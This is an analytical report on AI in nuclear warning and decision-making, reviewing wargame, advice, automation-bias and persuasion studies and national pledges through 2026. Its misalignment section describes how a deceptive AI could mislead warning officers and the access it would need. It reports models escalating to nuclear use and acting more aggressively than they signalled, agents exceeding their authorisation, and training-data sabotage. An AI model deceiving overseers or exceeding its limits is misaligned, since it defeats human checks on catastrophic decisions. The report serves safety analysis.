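Suppose, in the illustrative example, that a mistaken intelligence assessment persuaded officers that the chance of attack was 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The shared-model alarm that had implied a 9% chance of attack would now imply about 91%. The warning software would be no worse than before, but the earlier error in the intelligence would have made its false alarm believable.

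The 2022 wording does not define "critical", so it is unclear whether that wording covers the earlier assessment. Shanahan asks American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Readers of the assessment would then at least know what to check.

Commercial prediction tools raise a similar problem. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, 25,000 (78%) of them accurately. The magazine says that rate may be too low when the subject is nuclear war. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the product predicted. A program that predicts every day that a given country will not start a war will be right nearly every time, but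 it will never warn of one.

Enemies could also deliberately corrupt assessments. Shanahan mentions fake recordings of leaders making statements in a crisis, and disinformation meant to distort the signs analysts watch for.

### Options and time

A planning tool can influence a president by leaving options out. If it produces three options, he can compare them but cannot weigh a fourth that it rejected. Ranking has a milder effect because he can still read down the list, although he may not get far with only a few minutes to decide. A planner's approval of the list would probably satisfy the 2022 American pledge. The Lima sentence would be harder to satisfy if the president received only one option and had no time to ask for another, because it is doubtful that he would then control the decision. Section 1638 contains no rule on how software should present options.

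Cotton says that AI can give leaders more "decision space", but it can also take time away. If software produces a missile alert in five seconds, officers could have more time to think, but commanders may instead expect an answer sooner. Pressure to move faster can also come from abroad. Liao's account of Chinese aims is about acting before the opponent does, and Neuman told the 2025 panel that "we're going to lose" if the United States does not consider AI. If both sides use the time they save to act earlier, neither side's leaders will have more time to decide.

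Only the separate 2022 promises to give leaders enough time in a crisis address this problem directly, but they do not mention software or specify how many minutes.

### A conventional war that climbs

The commitments offer the least guidance on what happens before anyone considers using nuclear weapons. American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for operations that stop an enemy's missiles before they are launched, by cyberattack, sabotage or air strikes. *The New Republic* argues that AI makes such operations more tempting, because software that is supposed to predict a launch gives leaders a reason to strike first. The country under attack could mistake a conventional strike on its missiles for the start of a nuclear attack and launch the missiles it had left.

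AI that tracks mobile missile launchers and submarines could have the same effect without a strike. Shanahan warns that a state has more reason to use its forces early if it doubts they would survive, and even more if it thinks its enemy has also automated its decisions.

Armed forces already use AI at this level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) mentions Gospel, an Israeli system that turns battlefield data into recommendations, and AI for reconnaissance and command in Ukraine. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets much faster. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, as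 a warning against trusting AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. A mistake on that scale against a nuclear-armed country could cause a crisis in which its leaders consider using their nuclear weapons. This could happen even if a person approved every strike and no government broke any of the three commitments.

### Faulty systems and misaligned ones

A faulty system could cause all six effects. Its errors serve no purpose and tend to recur under the same conditions, as the Soviet satellite error of 1983 might have done whenever sunlight struck the clouds at the same angle. Engineers can find many of these errors by testing.

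A misaligned system would shape its output deliberately, so its errors could cluster when they best served its aim and were hardest for people to check. The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the illustrative example would no longer be informative, because a rate measured in tests does not predict the errors of a system that behaves differently outside them. Requiring a human to take part would also give less protection, because the system would be trying to mislead that person.

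Such a system would need enough access for its output to reach the warning teams, the advisers or the president. It would also have to influence the other sources they consult, or at least predict what those sources would show. Otherwise, radar data would contradict its output within minutes.

To deceive officers with a false warning, an AI system would also need to tell a real crisis from an exercise, judge what experienced officers would believe, keep its account consistent when they questioned it, and show none of this during testing. It would also need an aim that a false warning could advance. A nuclear war would advance few aims, and it would probably destroy the system's own computers. Smaller distortions are easier to imagine. A system trained to be persuasive might overstate its certainty so that officers kept relying on it, and one trained to win simulated wars might understate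 the risks of attacking.

The false-track filter could do none of this, because it sorts tracks by measurements such as speed and cannot plan or model the people who read its results. A language model that drafts assessments has more of the necessary skill, though it may see only the documents an analyst gives it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could combine that skill with wider access. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a general shift from narrow programs to such agents. Shanahan considers their adoption in military operations and intelligence "highly likely" and warns that enforcing limits on an advanced system is much harder than giving it a task.

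In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had probably attacked another company's systems in July, going well beyond what OpenAI had authorised. The incident shows that capable agents can exceed their limits, but not that one could get into a nuclear warning network or deceive the officers who run it.

Sabotage could produce some of the same effects as misalignment, even in a system with no aims of its own. An enemy who tampered with training data might teach a warning program to ignore one type of missile, and the program would perform normally until a missile of that type was launched. Defences against sabotage, such as controlling who supplies the data and checking the program's output against that of an independent one, would also help against misalignment.

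### Safeguards, and the case for better software

Separate sensors remain the best protection against a false alarm, whatever its cause, and they work best when people can see each sensor's data before any shared software interprets it. This is still possible under FORGE. The Space Force could keep a radar display that no satellite program feeds, but it would then have to maintain two systems when it has been trying to build one.

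Isolating networks works well against an agent that tries to get in from outside, but it does not protect against a flaw in software that the military has installed itself. Networks are also hard to keep isolated. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and a very large number of other networks and sensors feed into the nuclear ones or could. Even when a network is isolated, people still pass on intelligence from outside it, from memory or in briefing papers. Isolation therefore protects the launch order better than the information behind it.

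Trained sceptics were the safeguard that worked in 1979, 1980 and 1983. American crews today have good reason to be sceptical when 1,200 events out of 1,201 are false. If the filter removed 80% of the false ones, about 1 event in 240 would be real. Crews would be right to take each remaining event more seriously, but they would have less practice at recognising a false one. Anita McCorvey, who proposed the filter, told Sodders that she wanted to reduce what operators must read and evaluate so that "all they have to do is make the final decision". That would save crews a great deal of tedious work, but it would also remove much of the material they need to judge independently.

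Leaders are also reluctant to launch nuclear weapons, and no president has done so in response to a warning. This reluctance is probably a strong barrier against a single unexpected alarm. It is weaker when weeks of alarming assessments have persuaded a leader that an attack is coming, or when a conventional war is going badly and doing nothing also looks dangerous.

The case for using AI in warning is stronger than these limits suggest, because the existing system also makes mistakes. Agahi explains that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could detect patterns in sensor readings that are typical of broken equipment. A program that checked for malfunctions might well have caught the faulty chip of 1980. It would have had more trouble in 1979, because the test scenario was written to look like a real attack. Agahi accepts that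 recognising a launch is different from judging whether it is a threat, which takes an understanding of politics that AI may lack.

There is also some weak evidence from assessments. Rhombus Power's officials say their software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. The company sells the software, but its claim is plausible and suggests that keeping AI away from leaders would also have drawbacks.

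Suppose, in the illustrative example, that better software cut the shared model's false-alarm rate by 80%, from 0.1% to 0.02%. An alarm would then imply a 33% chance of attack instead of 9%, a large improvement but still far below the 99% that two independent sensors gave at the original error rate. To match them, the shared model would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, which nobody could demonstrate without an enormous number of realistic tests. Better software is therefore worth having within each chain of sensors, but it is a poor reason to join the chains together.

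On Blair's timeline, replacing the warning teams' assessment entirely with software might give a president up to three more minutes, but it would remove the people who check whether the alarm is real. Officers then take about five minutes to notify the president and gather advisers. Software that sped up this step would give the president more time to think while keeping the human check on the warning.

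## Experiments on AI advice and human trust, 2024–2026

Keeping people in the warning chain helps only if they can tell when the software is wrong, and every promise to keep a human in the loop rests on the assumption that they usually can. Since 2024, researchers have run two kinds of experiment that bear on this assumption. Some have put language models, the programs behind chatbots, into simulated crises to see what the models choose or recommend. Others have given people advice from a machine, or a conversation with one, and measured how often it changed their minds.

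### The first wargames

The early experiments had models act as governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several models run invented countries in a wargame. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that most of the models escalated. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

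Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. Kenneth Payne of King's College London writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts (Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive. Both report that the models' choices changed when the researchers changed the scenario.

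### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne thought that short or simplified games missed much of what matters in a crisis, such as reputation and learning, so he designed longer ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a larger army and 347 warheads. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

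On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose what intention to signal and what action to take. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal until the next turn.

The models chose from 30 options described in words, adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 ladder of escalation. Payne scored each option on a scale that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear alerts and demonstrations begin at 125, the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of a full strategic strike at 850. A nuclear move had a 5 to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident.

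At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table gives the number of times each model reached each level, calculated from Payne's percentages.

| Level reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
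|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2, both by simulated accident |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. No model chose one of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. Losing models sometimes reduced their violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves for which Payne could observe a response.

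The models did what they had signalled about 70% of the time. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its actions at middle levels and 60% at high levels were more aggressive than it had signalled. On one turn it signalled nuclear posturing but threatened a strategic strike. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

Payne describes this as a spontaneous attempt by the models to deceive. Their private reasoning partly supports him, since it includes plans to exploit how an opponent would read a signal. But the game required a signal and an action on every turn and allowed them to differ, so it encouraged bluffing, as poker does. The results are good evidence that a model can plan a deception, but weaker evidence that it would deceive officers who had asked it for an honest assessment.

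Deadlines greatly changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against rivals but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended runs and in all eight with a deadline. In one of those eight, after 18 turns of mostly restrained play, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned the campaign into all-out war. Claude won less often with a deadline, taking all six open-ended games against rivals but only two of six with a time limit.

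Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other scenario details, because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. He thinks the deadlines are the likelier cause, since GPT-5.2's behavior changed in the same way across several scenarios. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

### How much the rules explain

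Payne's rules rewarded escalation, so a model that kept escalating and conceded nothing was playing well for much of the game. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought a further advantage. A side won outright when its lead in territory reached five points. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but no condition for winning counted civilian deaths.

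The instructions added to this pressure. They described one country's leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini cited unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

Payne answers that the models behaved very differently from one another even though they received the same instructions and played both countries. This is a good reply to the claim that the instructions explain the differences between models. But it does not show that the models would have escalated as much under other rules, because all three played under the same ones.

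The sample is also small. Its 21 games were spread over six pairings and seven scenarios, which left Payne little room for repetition. He accepts that this is too few games for statistical confidence in every finding. He also expected the models to be replaced soon by newer versions that might behave differently.

Payne's broadest conclusion is that the nuclear taboo, the strong belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons, did little to restrain the models. He suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained leaders during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, or that the human taboo is more fragile than it looks because no crisis has tested it hard enough. A simpler explanation is that nobody dies in a wargame, and people might also use nuclear weapons more freely in one scored by territory. Payne had no human players to compare with the models.

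### Models that recommend instead of play

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, came closer to testing AI as an adviser by asking eight models to recommend what a real country should do in an invented situation. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected 380,560 answers.

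Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results offer the most direct comparison. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap exists because one study counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 27% of games that long. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules of Payne's games, their ongoing conflict and the model's role as a leader trying to win.

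The models' inconsistency is a more serious problem for anyone who wants advice. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. The share of prompts with such mixed answers was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. A planner who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced very different advice. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers are not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

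The advice also varied with the country being advised. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the client was North Korea, compared with about 10% when it was the United States. The advice may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear doctrines, so Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias. They read a smaller set of answers closely, and a quarter of those written for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

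More urgent wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for another Chinese model, GLM-4.7. It had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

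The multiple-choice format leaves out options a good adviser might suggest to the president, such as waiting for more information or contacting the other side privately. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. There is also no human baseline, so nobody can say whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 15% of these crises is more aggressive than the officers it would advise.

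The language of the question can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two fictional countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote nine rounds of escalation in advance and asked nine models to choose the last move. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues, who cite the paper as Touchent. Launching destroys the opponent and wins the game with no risk of retaliation, so this design rewards nuclear use even more openly than Payne's.

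Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to discuss nuclear attack is therefore a poor safeguard in a headquarters, where staff routinely present such questions as exercises.

### Whether people follow wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, trusted military advice. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether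 the recommendation was right.

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among the most experienced. The researchers compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to a new tool could leave them more trusting than no training would. The experiment cannot establish this, because the researchers measured people's experience rather than assigning it.

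Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the public group switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9.0% of rounds, and the cadets in 3.9%. The estimates are 18% for the public group and 8% for the cadets when counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

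Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap between the cadets and the public group, though they do not claim to have proved it. Skill may also explain some of it. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public group 52%. The task had only two possible answers, so the public group was close to guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The gap remained after adjusting statistically for practice scores, but the two groups also took the test three years apart, and the public group came from nine countries.

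The reported rate at which both the public and the cadets rejected correct AI advice, about 45% of rounds, is probably too high. If accurate, it would make distrust a much more common mistake than excessive trust. The rate is based on 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, and the design would produce about 1,560 and 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. The same problem would make the figures for excessive trust too low, because those count only rounds in which the participant changed their answer.

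Distrust is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

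A missile-warning program would arrive with an excellent test record, as the Space Force's false-track filter did. Officers would have good reason to trust it and would be least prepared for the errors that testing had missed. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

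The aircraft task could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an officer might fail to respond to a real launch because software had filtered it out.

### Whether an AI can win the argument

The cadets received a one-line recommendation, but a language model can also supply supporting arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts. The evidence was mixed on whether tailoring a message to the listener made it more persuasive.

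In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against people who persuade for a living or in competition. In three of their four experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was human or AI. The table shows how much further AI moved opinion, on average, than each group of human persuaders did.

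| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still won by 4.1 points.

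The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well.

The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the partner had made things up.

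In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months it had no detectable effect on a new donation.

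The fading offers little comfort, because a nuclear crisis would be over much sooner. Other differences from a nuclear crisis are more reassuring. The participants were volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, with no colleagues to consult and no duty to check the facts. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade. An officer would know that an assessment came from software and might expect mistakes.

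### What carries over to an adviser

None of this shows that an AI adviser would talk a president into a launch. Payne's models had to win a contest, whereas an adviser has to inform someone who can question or ignore the advice. His results are more relevant to using AI to predict an enemy leader's actions. An intelligence analyst might ask a model to play that leader, which is very close to what Payne's models did when they forecast each other's moves.

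Those forecasts were fairly accurate in open-ended games but sometimes badly wrong near a deadline. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. A model that learned an enemy's habits in peacetime could make the same mistake when that enemy was about to lose a war. However, Payne tested only how well models predict other models, and predicting a person is a different task.

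The models' written caution also did not reliably predict their actions. On one turn, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic strike. An AI adviser's caveats could likewise reassure a reader without changing its recommendation.

The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found affects advice whatever the stakes, because it appears before anyone reads the answer. It also means that a restrained answer in a test, a common form of assurance from developers, shows little if the same question might produce a nuclear threat on the next attempt. Payne's deadline games suggest that developers also need to test a model under the time limits in which people will use it.

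The West Point result gives some support to governments that rely on trained people. If two officers each accepted 8% of wrong advice and judged separately, they would both accept the same wrong advice less than 1% of the time. Officers who watch the same screen and talk to each other do not judge separately, so adding a second officer would give less protection than that figure suggests. The cadets could also compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft. A warning officer can make a similar check only if the system still shows the sensor data behind the software's conclusion.

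Hackenburg and colleagues' findings matter most for written assessments, where a model can make many claims. An analyst can check 37 claims in a day, but an adviser may have only ten minutes. Limiting the length of a text might therefore protect readers better than labeling it as AI-written. They cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. But when the researchers limited the AI's speed and length, it was still as persuasive as a coached debater, so a misaligned system could do harm even in a short memo.

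### The missing experiment

The studies divide the problem between them. The table shows what the AI and the people did in each.

| Study | What the AI did | What the people did | Nuclear subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Led a country | Took no part | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended an action | Received no advice | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | Lent its name to scripted advice | Cadets and public identified aircraft | No |
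| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued a case | Public rated policies and gave money | No |

None of these experiments put serving officers in front of a missile-warning display with advice from a real AI system. Payne mentions survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that asked people about nuclear weapons, but these studied how others see an automated force. The results suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control. This gives a government a motive to automate, but the experiments did not test whether its officers would catch a false alarm.

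A direct test would use warning crews in a realistic simulator. The software would usually be right, but would sometimes report an attack that was not happening or miss a real one. Some crews would see the satellite and radar data separately, and others would see only the software's combined verdict. The researchers would vary the time available and the political background. In some runs, they would instruct a language model to write a misleading assessment, as a misaligned system might. Former officials would play the president and his advisers and decide what to do with the crew's report.

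The hardest part would be making the errors rare enough. A crew that met a false alarm every hour would soon stop trusting the software, and the test would no longer resemble real duty. If each officer saw only one wrong verdict, telling an 8% rate of acceptance from a 4% rate by the usual statistical standards would take about 550 officers in each group. Researchers could present that many wrong verdicts by placing one or two in each of many routine exercises over several years, but only the armed forces could arrange this.

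## Other nuclear states, the United Nations and the Shenzhen understanding, 2025–2026

In 2022 only the United States, Britain and France had pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. By July 2026 the Arms Control Association listed statements on human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The wording varies, and only some of these governments promised anything about the warnings and advice that reach a leader before a decision.

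### Russia's objection to the vocabulary

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, and governments submitted comments. Russian officials called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. They described several ways of exercising control but opposed putting several common terms into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. These terms include "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement", and technical qualities such as predictability, reliability and explainability. The Arms Control Association quotes Russia from an unofficial machine translation, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

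The complaint about definitions is partly fair, since the three Western governments never explained what they meant in 2022 by "involvement" or "critical". But a government that dislikes an undefined term can propose a definition, as the sponsors of the 2023 American bill did for meaningful human control. Leaving out the technical terms would also remove the testable qualities. Engineers can measure how often a missile-warning program is wrong, so a rule about reliability would give other governments a figure to ask for, which a rule requiring only human control would not.

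In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the Russian government wrote that it ensures "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". It said this included strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broad and could cover warning and planning as well as launch. "A decisive role" is looser, because software could handle most of the process as long as a person made the final decision.

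Russia thus used "involvement" to describe its own practice after opposing a similar phrase in agreements. These positions are consistent if Russia is willing to describe what it does but does not want other governments to hold it to their interpretation of the words. That would fit the Arms Control Association's description of Russia's approach to military AI as generally unilateral.

Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteed retaliation, is hard to reconcile with the Russian sentence. If a crew of duty officers still has to launch the command missiles and is free to refuse, human judgement is decisive. If there is no longer a crew, the only human decision the government could point to is the one to switch the system on. In either case, Perimeter exists for a situation in which the highest leaders are dead or out of contact and so cannot oversee anything. Russia's report would be more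 informative if it covered that situation, because that is when a Russian launch is most likely to depend on machines.

### China's white paper

China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, a year after Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Chinese government called it essential that humans bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep control of "all relevant weapons systems", so that no weapon acts without authorisation.

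The white paper sets out China's position independently, so that position does not depend on a meeting with an American president who has since left office. It also covers both the weapons and the decision to use them. The unauthorised actions the Chinese government wants to prevent would include a missile firing without an order or an AI system sending a false order to a launch crew.

If the Chinese leadership ordered a launch in response to a false warning, the launch would be fully authorised. Humans would also bear ultimate responsibility for it, since responsibility rests with whoever gave the order, even if they were deceived. The white paper's sentence therefore does little to prevent the kind of launch that worries specialists most. It also states a general principle rather than a specific promise about Chinese forces, and does not mention nuclear weapons.

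### The states outside the treaty

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. None of the four contributed to the joint paper that the Western governments submitted to the treaty's 2022 conference.

In February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This is a promise about the future, and it covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could include decisions to put forces on alert or move warheads to their missiles, either of which might alarm Pakistan in a crisis. The promise does not cover the information on which such decisions rest.

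In its reply to resolution 79/239, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". Supporting a principle is weaker than promising to follow it. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" also means only the five that the treaty recognises, and Pakistan is not one of them, so the statement could be read strictly as a request to others. Pakistan's endorsement of the Seoul Blueprint is stronger evidence of its own position, because the Blueprint also covers the actions that inform a decision.

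Neither India's nor Pakistan's statement addresses how much time leaders would have to question a warning. Missiles fired between the two countries would arrive within minutes, so their leaders could have even less time than an American president.

Israel and North Korea are not on the Arms Control Association's list. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a pledge about who decides to use them would amount to admitting that it has them. A general statement about all military AI would avoid that problem.

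North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives the country's leader sole power to decide on the use of the weapons, but it also provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The law does not specify whether machines or officers would carry out the strike. Relying on officers with binding instructions would resemble the American standing orders of 1957 to 1968, while using a machine would be closer to the fully automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders considered but did not build. Either way, the provision is meant to deter an attempt to kill the leadership. A pledge of human control would weaken the threat of automatic retaliation, so North Korea has a reason not to make one.

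### What Washington changed in 2026

The Trump administration restated the American pledge in May 2026, in its report for the NPT Review Conference. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The Biden administration had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" those decisions.

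The administration's addition of "in all cases" in 2026 rules out exceptions, even for an extreme emergency. Supporters of an American dead hand, who wanted software to act when an attack left no time for a president to decide, could otherwise have argued for such an exception. Under the 2026 wording, a system that chose and authorised a response by itself after an attack on Washington would violate the commitment.

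The administration also dropped "all actions critical to", which could either widen the pledge or weaken it. Without the undefined word "critical", nobody has to argue about which intelligence summaries are important enough to count. But the pledge now requires a human for "informing" as a whole, rather than for every critical action. Replacing the Pentagon's missile-warning teams with software and keeping one officer to read the result to the president would have broken the 2022 pledge. Under the 2026 wording, the Pentagon could argue that a human was still in the loop for informing the president.

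The administration may have intended none of this and only shortened a long sentence. Even so, it kept the sentence, although Trump is hostile to most restrictions on AI. He has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. The administration also kept the word "informing", which Congress had left out of section 1638, so its stated policy still covers more than the statute does.

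In its report to the same conference, France noted the joint commitment of August 2022 in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. By referring to the earlier text, it kept the broader wording.

| State | What humans keep | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", "in all cases" | Yes, through the word "informing" |
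| France, 2026 | Refers to the 2022 joint commitment | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| Russia, 2026 | "A decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | Only if they belong to "the field of nuclear weapons" |
| China, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility", and control of "relevant weapons systems" | No |
| India, February 2026 | Control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No |
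| Pakistan, reply to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control" of decisions on use | Not in the reply, but yes in the Seoul Blueprint |

The governments whose commitments clearly cover warning and advice have all endorsed language that derives from the Western texts of 2022. Russia, China and India each wrote their own wording. A common text limited to the narrowest of these terms, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, would commit none of them to anything new. Adding the word "informing" would commit China and India to a good deal more.

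In 2025 the UN General Assembly devoted a resolution to AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Assembly resolutions on arms control are recommendations, so each government is still committed only to what it has chosen to say. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce the principle of human control.

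### The September summit and the incident channel

The United States and China began to discuss AI more broadly in autumn 2026. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, and Xi came to Washington in September. According to a White House fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and to hold the next meeting by November. They also agreed on a channel for contacting each other about SI incidents.

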